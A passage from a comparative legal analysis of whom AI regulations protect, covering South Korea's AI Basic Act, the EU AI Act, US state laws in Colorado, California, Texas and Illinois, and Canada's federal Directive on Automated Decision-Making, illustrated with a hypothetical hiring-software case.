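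The impact assessment in Article 35 comes closest to a duty owed to the public, since it concerns the fundamental rights of "people" and tells operators to consider groups that are especially vulnerable to AI. But operators need only "endeavor" to carry one out, and the ministry cannot order a company to do so or fine it for failing to. Instead, the act creates an incentive by requiring public bodies to give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed. That may influence a company that sells to ministries and hospitals, but it gives A little reason to assess software sold only to private employers.

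The guideline on operators' duties goes a little further than the statute. It distinguishes users whom the AI directly affects from users whom it does not. C is in the second group, because the software scores applicants, not C. For such cases, the guideline recommends that operators design their user protection plans with affected persons in mind. It also recommends that developers consider affected persons' rights when testing a system and take account of their opinions every three or six months.

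D would benefit if A followed this advice, but Park finds no basis for it in the statute, so D could not insist on it. Companies also can't be sure whether a court would follow the act's word, "user", or its evident purpose. A cautious company might protect both groups, while one that wanted to save money could point to the statute and protect only its customers.

Rules on labelling AI-generated content have moved in the same direction. The act requires operators to tell users when a picture or recording is artificial, but the user who asked for it already knows that. The people at risk are those who see or hear it later. The government's decree and guidelines therefore accept a simple on-screen label or logo inside the service and impose stricter rules once someone downloads or shares the content. The operator must then include a marking that people can perceive or that a machine can read.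 If only a machine can read it, the operator must also tell people at least once, visibly or audibly, that AI made the content. For realistic deepfakes, people must be able to perceive the marking itself. Park observes that, in practice, this protects third parties even though the rule mentions only users.

### Where the amendment stands

The presidential council gave the instruction to protect the "affected person" in item 34 of South Korea's national AI action plan (final version dated 25 February 2026). In the same item, it told the ministry to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, clarify how far developers are responsible for what happens later in the supply chain, and improve the transparency rules.

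D needs both the new word and the new division of duties. With only the new word, A and B would owe protection to applicants they never meet. With only the new division, C would have duties, but only towards people who receive AI products or services.

The ministry's study group of about 50 people began work at the end of March and has separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society, as 이 reported. The civil society division matters for D because civil society groups have campaigned for protection of affected citizens since before the act took effect. The drafters may offer alternative versions of disputed clauses, so it is hard to predict whether the change in who is protected will survive in the ministry's final text.

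Between 22 June and 3 August, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bills cover subjects such as AI agents, security in public bodies, training data and labelling, and none of those described in the article would change who is protected. Amendments in force since 21 July concern public purchasing and support for groups vulnerable to AI (Edaily, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*).

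In September, Cha Ji-ho and other members proposed a separate bill that would let citizens demand an explanation or a review of AI judgments in public services, according to 김미정 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*. It would help someone whom software had refused a benefit, but not D, who works for a private company.

On 6 November, the presidential council adopted principles for all future AI legislation, as 김 (2026) described in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Ministries should amend existing laws before they write new ones, which suits item 34. The council also prefers clearer rules for companies to additional duties. Opponents of the change could cite this preference, because C has no duties under the guidelines and would acquire some. Supporters could answer that the legislators always meant deployers to have duties and that the amendment would only make this clear.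 They could also cite the council's exception for swift legislation where AI misuse poses a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing law is inadequate, although an ordinary hiring decision would be a weak example of misuse.

Business opposes the change less than one might expect. In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for special treatment of AI that companies use only internally, but it left high-impact AI out of that request. Read literally, its proposal would not cover a bank's loan software or an employer's automated hiring tool. As of early December 2026, the act still protects "users". The ministry published a draft of its formal notice on operators' high-impact duties in March but had not finalized it when the federation made its request.

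### The doctor with a diagnostic tool

The schemes treat A, B, C and D as four separate parties, but one person can hold two of these positions. When a doctor reads scans with a diagnostic tool under a public hospital's authority, the hospital is the deployer under the EU act, the patient is the affected person, and the doctor is one of the people through whom the hospital oversees the system. If the doctor also buys the tool for a private practice, the doctor is the deployer there. If the doctor uses an app at home to assess a mole on their own arm, this is private use, and the doctor is in the patient's position.

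A bad result may also harm the hospital doctor, who could face disciplinary proceedings after relying on a tool that missed a tumour. The doctor is then an affected person in the widest sense, but could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation of the result, because the tool assessed the patient. The doctor benefits instead from the provider's duty to give the hospital usable instructions, including information about the tool's accuracy and limits.

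In South Korea, "a person who receives AI products" could mean the hospital that bought the tool or the doctor who reads its output. The guidelines' approach suggests it means the hospital, but either way the patient is not a user. A tool that leaves the doctor in control will usually not count as high-impact, and the decree exempts digital medical products that comply with medical law from some or all of the operators' duties. Korean patients therefore depend mainly on medical law, which has always protected them as patients.

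### The worker who operates a system that watches them

A call-centre agent uses software that suggests answers during each call and then scores the agent's performance. Under the EU act, the employer is the deployer because the agent uses the software on the employer's terms, but the agent is still protected as an affected person. Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers, and an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it starts using one. Because the agent also operates the software, the employer must see that the agent knows enough about AI to use it properly.

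Platform work is a hard case for the professional-use exclusion. A delivery platform decides how its app allocates jobs and ranks couriers, so the platform uses the ranking system under its authority, and the courier is the person the system ranks. A quick reading could mistake a self-employed courier for a deployer, because the courier uses the app to earn a living and that use is professional.

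A supervisor may have a conflict of interest. For example, an employer may ask a team leader to oversee the scoring software while paying them a bonus that depends on the team's scores. The act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not expressly require them to be independent of the result.

Under the Korean guidelines, the employer is the user. The decree lets operators give notice of AI in a contract, a manual or an on-screen display, among other places. A call-centre agent might see an on-screen notice simply because they operate the software. A warehouse worker who is timed by ceiling cameras and never logs in to anything would probably see no notice.

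It is also unclear whether such monitoring is high-impact in South Korea. At the seminar in November, Kang Ji-won said companies cannot easily tell how the act treats personnel decisions other than hiring, 김 reported. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok and other members would settle this by adding AI that significantly influences job placement, the allocation of tasks or personnel management to the list of high-impact uses. It would cover workers and others who provide labour, which could include the courier. But a longer list would mostly give A and B more duties towards employers unless the protected party also changes.

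### The private chatbot user

Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or advice about a divorce is not a deployer under the EU act, because the use is personal. They owe no duties but can still be an affected person, since the answers may influence what they do. The provider must make sure they know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The ban on harmful manipulation also protects them.

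The exclusion leaves other people with less protection. Suppose a parent pastes five applications for a nanny job into a chatbot and interviews only the two it ranks highest. The parent is hiring for the family, not a business, so the exclusion probably applies. A nursery that did the same would be a deployer. The rejected applicants are in the same position as D, except that nobody has a deployer's duties towards them. The exclusion probably also covers a person at home who makes a fake sexual image of a neighbour. The AI Act would then bind the company that supplies the tool, but the neighbour would have to rely on criminal or civil law against the person who made the image. Park notes a similar gap in the Korean act, which does not apply to end users, although they make most deepfakes.

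South Korea's term suits private chatbot users well, since they do receive an AI service and the operator owes them notice directly. Park accepts that consumers deserve more protection than employers and hospitals, but would provide it through consumer law. Another regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, is planning a separate law to protect users of AI services. 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*, reported that the law, as outlined on 30 November, would restrict chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence and require AI agents to check with the user before doing anything important. If an agent caused harm without having checked, a court would presume the company negligent.

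Even here the word "user" leaves people out. At the same event, the lawyer Kim Ha-na described a teenager who dies after conversations with a chatbot, and a family that sues but cannot prove the company was at fault. Kim proposed requiring companies to keep records of conversations and giving users a right to see them. In that case the user is dead, so the family would need the right.

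## Consumers in US state laws

D bought nothing from Employer C and never used A's software, but most US state laws on automated decisions give D rights only as a "consumer".

State AI laws take the word "consumer" from two older kinds of statute. Consumer protection acts forbid businesses to deceive the public and let a state's attorney general sue those that do. Privacy acts, which many states have passed since California's in 2018, let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them. States built their AI rules on the enforcement powers and definitions in these acts. Colorado put its AI law inside its consumer protection act, so a breach counts as a deceptive trade practice, and took the core of its definition of a consumer from its privacy act. Texas copied the definition in its privacy act word for word. California wrote its rules on automated decisions as regulations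 under its privacy act.

This borrowing can exclude people like D. State privacy acts usually don't cover people in their working lives, so that rights designed for customers don't apply to personnel files. If an AI law copies that exclusion, it also fails to cover job applicants scored by hiring software.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado's first attempt at regulating AI, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined a consumer as "an individual who is a Colorado resident". It covered decisions on education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

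The act would have required the developer of a high-risk system to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer that followed certain provisions, such as giving deployers specified information, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Deployers would also have owed a duty of reasonable care, as the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) notes. If D lived in Denver, both A and C would have owed D this duty even before D applied.

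Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's AI consumer protection law. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, and its duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. A later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) reports that legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026 at a special session in August 2025. x.AI sued in April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Polis signed its replacement on 14 May.

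### Colorado's present definition

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts from the privacy act, where a consumer is "a Colorado resident acting only in an individual or household context". The Colorado General Assembly's *SB190* (2021), the bill that became the privacy act, went on to exclude anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. SB 26-189 refers only to the first half of that definition, and then adds three groups:

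- an "employee", in the sense of the state's wage law;
- "a job applicant who is a Colorado resident";
- "any individual whose access to, eligibility for, or opportunity in Colorado" a company doing business in the state evaluates in a consequential decision.

People applying for housing in Colorado don't have to live there to count as consumers under the state's AI act. If a family in Wyoming applies to rent a flat in Denver and the landlord's software scores them, the act covers them. It doesn't cover a Denver family applying for a flat in Utah, because it applies only to housing in Colorado. Employees don't have to live in the state either, since the residence condition applies only to job applicants.

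The definitions are poorly drafted because they are circular. The clause on "any individual" defines a consumer by reference to a consequential decision, while the act defines a consequential decision as one about a consumer. A court would probably ignore the circularity and ask whether the company had evaluated an individual for something the act covers, such as a job or a loan, because otherwise the clause would protect nobody.

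It is also unclear how the general clause fits with the one on job applicants. An employer could argue that legislators specifically required applicants to be residents and did not mean the general clause to cover nonresident applicants. But the clause on job applicants can be read as protecting Coloradans who apply for work elsewhere with a company that does business in Colorado, and the general clause as protecting nonresidents who apply for work in Colorado. Under this reading, neither clause is redundant, and the word "includes" suggests that the legislators were adding groups to the definition.

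### What the new act leaves out

Some people who meet the definition still have few or no rights, because the act exempts the organisation, the decision or the technology.

| Exemption | What it covers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Hospitals, health plans and others subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and contractors working for them | A general notice to patients about advanced technologies; more detail if software decides on financial help; full rights for job applicants and staff |
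| Insurance | Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on their use of algorithms | That law; full rights for job applicants and staff |
| Medical products | Devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, and research it supervises | Federal rules |
| Commercial choices | Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation | Other consumer law |
| Security | Cybersecurity, fraud prevention, and checks for money laundering and sanctions | Other law |
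| Simple tools | Calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets without machine learning | Other law |
| Tools that only prepare information | Software that someone uses only to summarise, organise or translate material for a human to review | Other law |
| General chatbots | Those that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid it | Rights against a company that uses one for such a decision anyway are uncertain |

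The exemption for fraud prevention mentions identity verification, so a person may have no rights under the act if a bank refuses her because its software failed to match her to her own passport photograph.

The act still covers lenders and schools, but they do not have to send duplicate notices. For example, a lender that refuses a loan can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as that notice also includes the information Colorado requires.

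### What people lost and gained

The main loss is that A and C no longer have a duty under this act to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, though existing discrimination law still applies to both. The new act also voids any contract term that shifts liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party, except where the deployer used the software in a way the developer did not intend. Legal services are no longer on the list of covered decisions. An employment decision now counts only if it could create "an employer-employee relationship", a condition the 2024 act did not contain.

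The gains for consumers are smaller. The definition of a consumer now includes people outside Colorado who seek something in the state. A consumer who receives an adverse decision must get a description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. Consumers also have rights to correct data and to ask for human review, but the 2024 act already included versions of both.

Since the 2024 act never took effect, Coloradans lost a promise of protection, not protection they had ever enjoyed.

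### The lawsuit, the draft rules and federal pressure

x.AI's lawsuit has outlived the law it challenged. On 8 October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the litigation as continuing and enforcement as suspended. But the suit attacked the 2024 act, and so did Weiser's promise not to enforce concern that act. Neither gives companies much reason to expect a reprieve in January. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so x.AI would probably have to bring new arguments against the new act, which no longer contains the duty to prevent discrimination.

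The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His department published a first draft on 11 August and the interim draft on 6 October. The August draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back. The extension is relevant to Company B, which resells A's software. The statute already counts a company that sells a covered tool as a developer, so B owes C documentation about the tool.

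Business groups want more time. Crenshaw asked that duties under the rules start at least twelve months after the final text, and complained that the department had not estimated what compliance would cost. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed for stronger rules. The legislature has given the department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra employee.

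The federal government has been pushing against state AI laws for a year. President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, the Justice Department set up a litigation task force, and the White House made a proposal in March 2026 (GLACIS 2026). According to GLACIS, a compliance company, only Congress or a court can override a state law, and neither had done so by June. Colorado's own legislature repealed the 2024 act, though federal pressure and the lawsuit were part of the background.

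Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that another federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the ban was repealed. Notice and correction rights are less obvious targets for that objection. State laws that still forbid discriminatory effects, such as Illinois's, may be more exposed.

### California: everyone who lives there

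California's privacy act defines a consumer, in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code, as "a natural person who is a California resident". It uses the residence test from tax rules, under which a person is a resident if they are in California for more than a temporary purpose, or if their permanent home is there and they are temporarily away. The definition therefore covers a student from Fresno who spends a year in Boston, but not a tourist in Los Angeles.

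The definition does not depend on what the person is doing. Temporary exemptions from the act for most data about workers, job applicants and business contacts expired at the start of 2023. The new rules on automated decisions expressly cover independent contracting as well as employment.

California's law, unlike Colorado's, protects freelancers, but it leaves out the outsiders Colorado covers. It also applies to far fewer companies. Zweifel-Keegan explains that it covers only businesses that have revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's law has no minimum size and covers nonprofits.

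### Texas: a narrow definition that does little

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) defines a consumer as "a resident of this state acting only in an individual or household context" and excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". A job applicant is acting in an employment context, so D is not a consumer even if D has always lived in Texas.

This affects D less than one might expect, because the Texas Legislature used the word "consumer" in only two places. Government agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and consumers can complain through the attorney general's website. The act's prohibitions cover other categories of people. The ban on manipulating people into self-harm or crime covers any "person", and the ban on social scoring by government covers natural persons and groups. The ban on discrimination covers a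 "protected class", meaning people who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability.

D can therefore benefit from the discrimination ban without being a consumer. The greater obstacle is proving intent, because the ban applies only to companies that develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate. Evidence that the software rejects far more older applicants does not prove intent by itself. An employer that bought biased software in good faith has probably not broken this law.

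The exclusion could still lead to disputes over complaints. The attorney general may demand documents from a company after receiving a complaint through the website, and the company might object that a rejected applicant had no right to use the website. The objection is not strong, since the provision on investigations refers to "a complaint" without requiring that it come from a consumer.

### Illinois: protection through employment law

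Illinois instead amended its anti-discrimination law, the Human Rights Act, through the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773). Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in matters from recruitment to dismissal. Unlike in Texas, the employer's intent does not matter. An employer also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and must notify employees when it uses AI in these employment matters.

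An "employee" is someone who performs paid services "within this State for an employer", so protection depends on where the person works. The law covers a nurse who lives in Indiana and works at a Chicago hospital, but not one who lives in Chicago and works at a hospital in Indiana.

The Illinois law covers job applicants less clearly than summaries often suggest. It mentions "recruitment" and "hiring", but it protects "employees", and its definition of that term includes apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships without mentioning other job applicants. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) pointed out the omission before the governor signed the bill.

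An employer could argue that legislators knew how to include applicants when they wanted to, because a neighbouring passage on pregnancy refers to "a job applicant or employee". But a hiring rule that protected only existing employees would cover hardly anyone except staff applying for another post in the same company, so a court would probably include applicants. If it did not, D would be most likely to lose the notice, though D could still rely on an older part of the act that forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of unlawful discrimination, whether or not they use AI.

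### Four hard cases

The table applies each state's law to four people. It assumes that the company is large enough for California's rules, that software made the decision without human involvement, and that the job, contract, loan or treatment is in the state concerned.

| | Colorado | California | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant who lives in another state | Probably protected | Not a consumer | Not a consumer, but the discrimination ban applies | Probably protected |
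| Resident freelancer bidding for a contract | Decision not covered | Protected | Not a consumer, but the discrimination ban applies | Probably not an employee |
| Resident sole trader seeking a business loan | Probably protected | Protected | Not a consumer; the discrimination ban may apply | Outside this employment law |
| Patient who lives in another state | General notice only | Not a consumer | Entitled to be told about AI | Outside this employment law |

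A remote job's location can be as uncertain as the applicant's. Suppose D lives in Kansas and applies to a Denver company for a job that D would do from home. It is unclear whether this is an "opportunity in Colorado". D could argue that it is, because the employer, the payroll and the manager are all there. The company could answer that D would never set foot in the state. The equivalent argument would be harder for D in Illinois, because the definition of an employee there depends on services performed within the state.

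A Californian who applies for an office job in Denver may have rights under California law as a resident of that state and under Colorado law because she is seeking work there. California's rules apply if the employer does business in California and is large enough. An applicant from Kansas has rights only under Colorado law.

Suppose a platform's software ranks a freelance illustrator in Boulder last and a client gives the contract to somebody else. She is an individual and a Colorado resident, but the new act does not cover the decision because a contract for services doesn't create an employer-employee relationship. She would have had a better argument under the 2024 act, which covered any "employment opportunity", though it is doubtful whether a single commission is one. The Illinois Human Rights Act separately protects "nonemployees", including contractors and consultants, from harassment,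 which suggests that they are not employees under Illinois's AI rules.

A baker who trades under her own name is not acting "only in an individual or household context" when she applies for a business loan. In Colorado she has to rely on the clause about "any individual", which does not mention the purpose of the loan. If she had set up a company and the company applied, neither Colorado nor California would treat it as a consumer, because both protect only human beings.

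California's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which applies only to people who borrow for personal, family or household reasons. A baker can therefore have rights over how a bank's software assesses her for a business loan that she would often lack if the same bank assessed her for a car loan. In Texas, a federally insured bank that follows all banking laws counts as complying with the state's ban on AI discrimination.

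A Wyoming resident treated at a Denver hospital gets only the general notice, as a Denver resident would, because the hospital is exempt. But Colorado's exemption covers a health care provider only if it operates "from a location within Colorado". If a Utah clinic does business in Colorado by video and its software denies a Denver patient an appointment with a specialist, the clinic must give her a notice, an account of the decision and the chance of a human review. Her local hospital would not have to give her any of these for the same decision.

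Under Texas law, a provider that uses AI in health care must disclose it to "the recipient of the service or treatment", so a patient who lives in New Mexico has the same right to disclosure as one who lives in Texas.

### Whether residence is a good test

A state has the strongest claim to legislate for its own residents. They elect its legislature and pay for its attorney general, and a state that tried to regulate dealings entirely outside its borders would risk a constitutional challenge. If every state protected only its own residents, each applicant would be covered by exactly one state's law, and no company would face conflicting duties towards the same person. A company can also usually find out where someone lives before it makes a decision.

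The argument about authority is weaker than it looks, because a state also has a good claim to regulate jobs, homes and hospitals within its borders, whoever applies to them. Employment law has long worked this way. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California enforce a ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though almost all the farms were in other states. A large effect on other states is not enough by itself to make a state law unconstitutional. A state needs a real connection with the case, and residence is only one kind of connection.

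Residence can also be uncertain. A CV may give only an email address, and someone who has just moved, or who divides the year between two states, may not know which state they are resident in. An employer that wants to give rights only to residents has to ask everyone where they live, and so collects more personal data to apply a privacy law.

The strongest objection to protecting only state residents is that it treats applicants for the same job unequally. If C is in San Francisco and its software rejects two applicants for one vacancy, one living in Oakland and the other in Reno, only the Oakland applicant can demand information about how the software treated her. C might choose to give everyone this information, because sorting applicants by state costs money, but the Reno applicant has no right to it.

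Colorado's mixed definition deals with that case but leaves employers less certain about who counts as a consumer. An employer in Denver should assume that any applicant for a job there may be a consumer, but it cannot be sure about remote workers. An employer elsewhere that does business in Colorado still has to find out which of its applicants live in the state. Illinois's test of where the work takes place is simpler for ordinary jobs. It would not suit loans or insurance, which have no workplace, and this may be one reason why states that regulate many kinds of decision in a single law keep using residence as the test.

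## Clients in Canada's federal directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making protects "clients", regardless of their nationality or where they live. A client can be a pensioner in Halifax, a drug company in Basel or a woman in Dakar who wants to visit her brother in Montreal. But only federal bodies have to follow the directive, and some of the largest are exempt.

### A class that follows from the decision

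The directive takes its protected class from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. In 1985, in a case about two prisoners in segregation, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a public authority owes a duty of fairness to a person whose "rights, privileges or interests" its decision affects.

The directive applies almost the same test to decisions that software makes or helps to make. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorized official makes under an act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative and that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The government amended the directive in 2025 after its fourth review. The draft for that review, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024),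 kept this definition.

The directive covers decisions that affect rights, privileges or interests, and each of these terms brings in different people. Someone who meets the legal conditions for unemployment benefits has a right to them. A woman in Dakar who applies for a visa has no right to enter Canada, but a visa is a privilege, so the decision on her application still counts. A person under investigation may not have lost anything yet, but has an interest in keeping a job and a reputation.

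The 2023 text calls procedural fairness a "guiding principle" of government decision-making and explains that the law requires more of it for decisions that matter more to the person concerned. In practice, people should know what the decision-maker is considering, have a chance to respond and get an impartial decision. The best-known case is that of Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen who had lived in Canada illegally for years and had four children there. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that officials owed her fairness, including written reasons, when they decided whether she could stay. The 2024 draft removed the definition of procedural fairness but kept the principle in the preamble.

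The directive is an instruction to officials, not a law. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that such instructions bind departments internally but give outsiders no rights, so a client who wants to challenge a decision has to rely on appeals, judicial review or other existing routes.

### Who is a client

The directive's parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital, defines clients as individuals, businesses and their representatives "served by or using" the government's internal or external services. The directive itself does not define the term.

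The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that clients include Canadians and non-Canadians, in Canada or abroad, as well as federal employees. The incorporated baker is a client if her company applies for a federal permit, although she would struggle to get an explanation under the EU AI Act and is not a consumer under Colorado or California law.

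The guide evidently treats the person a decision is about as the client, whether or not they asked for anything. It lists the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, along with decisions on benefits, entry to Canada, public service jobs and new medicines. "Served" is therefore an odd word for some clients, such as a fisheries company under investigation.

The definition is less helpful to people affected by a decision about somebody else. When a drug company applies for permission to sell a medicine, the client is the company, not the patients who will take the medicine. If software helps officials approve an unsafe drug, patients suffer even though the client got the approval it wanted. South Korea's guidelines leave patients out in much the same way.

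Family members are clients in some applications and not in others. The brother in Montreal is not a client when his sister applies for a visitor visa, although a refusal affects him too. If he were sponsoring his wife for permanent residence, he would be a client, because the immigration department assesses sponsors as well as the people they sponsor.

### Why "Canadians" became "clients"

Until 2023 the directive was inconsistent about whom it protected. Its objective was to reduce risks to "Canadians", while its scope clause referred to decisions about "a client". *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* recommended using "clients" throughout. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, members of the secretariat's policy team, wrote the review for a consultation that began in April 2022.

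Their main reason was that federal decisions also affect permanent residents, asylum seekers, foreign students and people with work permits. Some decisions affect people who have never been to Canada, such as visa applicants and the foreign targets of Canadian sanctions. They also wanted the directive to use the same terms as the government's other policies.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022) summarises 20 submissions, about two-thirds of them from federal bodies. Most commenters agreed that the directive should cover more than Canadians, but some disliked the new word "client", arguing, among other things, that it misdescribes the relationship between a government and the people it serves. They suggested "people", "general public" or "residents of Canada" instead. "Residents of Canada" would have excluded the visa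 applicants whom the change was meant to include.

Others worried that the directive would no longer take account of Canadians who are affected by a decision without being its subject, like the patients in the drug example. The secretariat kept "clients" but added "Canadian society" to the objective. The objective therefore includes the patients, but the directive gives them nothing specific, because notices and explanations go to clients.

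The same review extended the directive to cover federal employees. The directive had applied only to services for people outside government, so it did not cover the government's own hiring and promotion. Bitar and colleagues noted press reports that the public service had used automated systems to shortlist candidates for executive posts, as part of a campaign to make its leadership more diverse. They warned that a biased tool could undermine that aim.

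The amended directive took effect in April 2023. If D applied to a federal department that used A's software to score CVs, D would now be a client, and so would a civil servant seeking promotion through the same system. A department that only receives email or data storage services from another department usually doesn't have this protection, because those services involve no decision about an individual employee.

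The 2024 draft used the term "clients" even more consistently. It required an explanation for "clients", which would include businesses, whereas the 2023 text required one for "affected individuals".

### The bodies the directive binds

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the guide. It does not apply to provinces or cities, which run most of Canada's hospitals, schools and welfare offices.

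The Canada Revenue Agency is the most important federal exception, because the act that created it keeps it outside the directive. The agency collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit. The directive therefore does not protect a parent whom the agency's software wrongly flags as ineligible for that benefit, though it can cover a worker refused Employment Insurance, which another department runs.

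The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces but covers the Department of National Defence, so a rejected applicant's position may depend on which of the two was responsible for the software. National security systems are exempt too, but the Government of Canada advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as much of the directive as they can without harming security.

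The 2023 text also excluded seven agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ending that exclusion, and the guide's examples of excluded bodies do not include these agents.

The directive also exempts older systems, covering only those that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified later. Applying an old system to a new group of clients counts as a significant modification. Many visitors who don't need a visa must get an electronic travel authorization from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) before flying to Canada. This authorization is older than the rule. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software makes the final decision to approve some applications,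 and the department did not have to assess the software's impact.

Compliance has been slow even where the directive applies. Three years after it took effect, departments had published five impact assessments. Mabkhout counted 32 in 2026, when the government's public register listed more than 400 AI systems in use, in development or under consideration. Many of those systems do not make or support administrative decisions, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many assessments are missing. But Mabkhout reasonably concludes that the directive has had a limited effect so far.

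### The lapsed bill on private AI

The directive does not bind private companies. If Employer C is a shop in Toronto, D is not a client, even if C uses the same software as a federal department.

Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022, was supposed to deal with cases like this. One part of it, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated companies that make, supply or manage "high-impact" AI systems. The Act defined harm in terms of individuals, so it would not have mattered whether D was anybody's customer. It excluded federal institutions, which would have stayed under the directive. If the bill became law, the secretariat planned to adopt its definition of bias.

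The bill was still before a House of Commons committee when prorogation ended the session in January 2025. Government bills that have not passed normally lapse when a session ends. After the April 2025 election, Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, said the government would not bring back the bill's AI part in its old form.

Canada has no general AI law, only a patchwork of federal and provincial rules. The federal privacy act for businesses covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants, so D might learn about the software from the advertisement. Quebec goes further by requiring companies that make a fully automated decision about someone to tell them, explain the main reasons if they ask, and let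 them put their case to a member of staff.

### The four impact levels

Before a department uses an automated system for administrative decisions, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. The department fills it in when it starts designing the system and again before launch, and publishes the final version.

| Level | Likely effects | Duration | Share of maximum score |
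|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | Permanent | 76–100% |

The relevant effects are those on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. Some of these categories refer to communities as well as individuals, so the patients in the drug example count here even though they are not clients. The department's duties become stricter as the level rises. At Levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision.

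The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

- the project: 22
- the system: 17
- the algorithm: 15
- the type of decision: 8
- the impact on people and the environment: 52
- the data: 55

The department answers another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, about what it is doing to reduce the risks. It can deduct 15% from its risk score if it scores at least 80% on these, and nothing otherwise.

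A system with the most serious possible answer to every question about impact would score 52 points, or 31% of the total, which on its own is only enough for Level II. Level III requires about 86 points, so a system also needs high scores for things like sensitive data or an algorithm that is hard to explain. A simple rule that applies a few facts to life-changing decisions could therefore be assigned a lower level than its effects warrant.

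The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has not checked whether its system might harm disabled clients could therefore score lower than one that has checked and found a risk. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice this, and at Level II and above the department must consult an outside expert.

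### A visitor visa from Dakar

The woman in Dakar would encounter one of the first systems to go through this process. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the department began a pilot in 2018 that used computer analytics to sort online visitor visa applications from China. On 24 January 2022, it announced that it was extending the method to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

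The software first looks for routine applications, including some from people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). If an application is routine, the software approves the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checks that the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The software sorts the other applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess them in full. It cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

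The department published its assessment of the system on 21 January 2022, three days before the announcement. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, gives the result as Level II. All seven assessments the department had published by then had the same result, including one for a tool that helps process refugee sponsorships. This might mean that the questionnaire does not distinguish well between systems, though the refugee tool is less powerful than it sounds because it only approves sponsors in routine cases.

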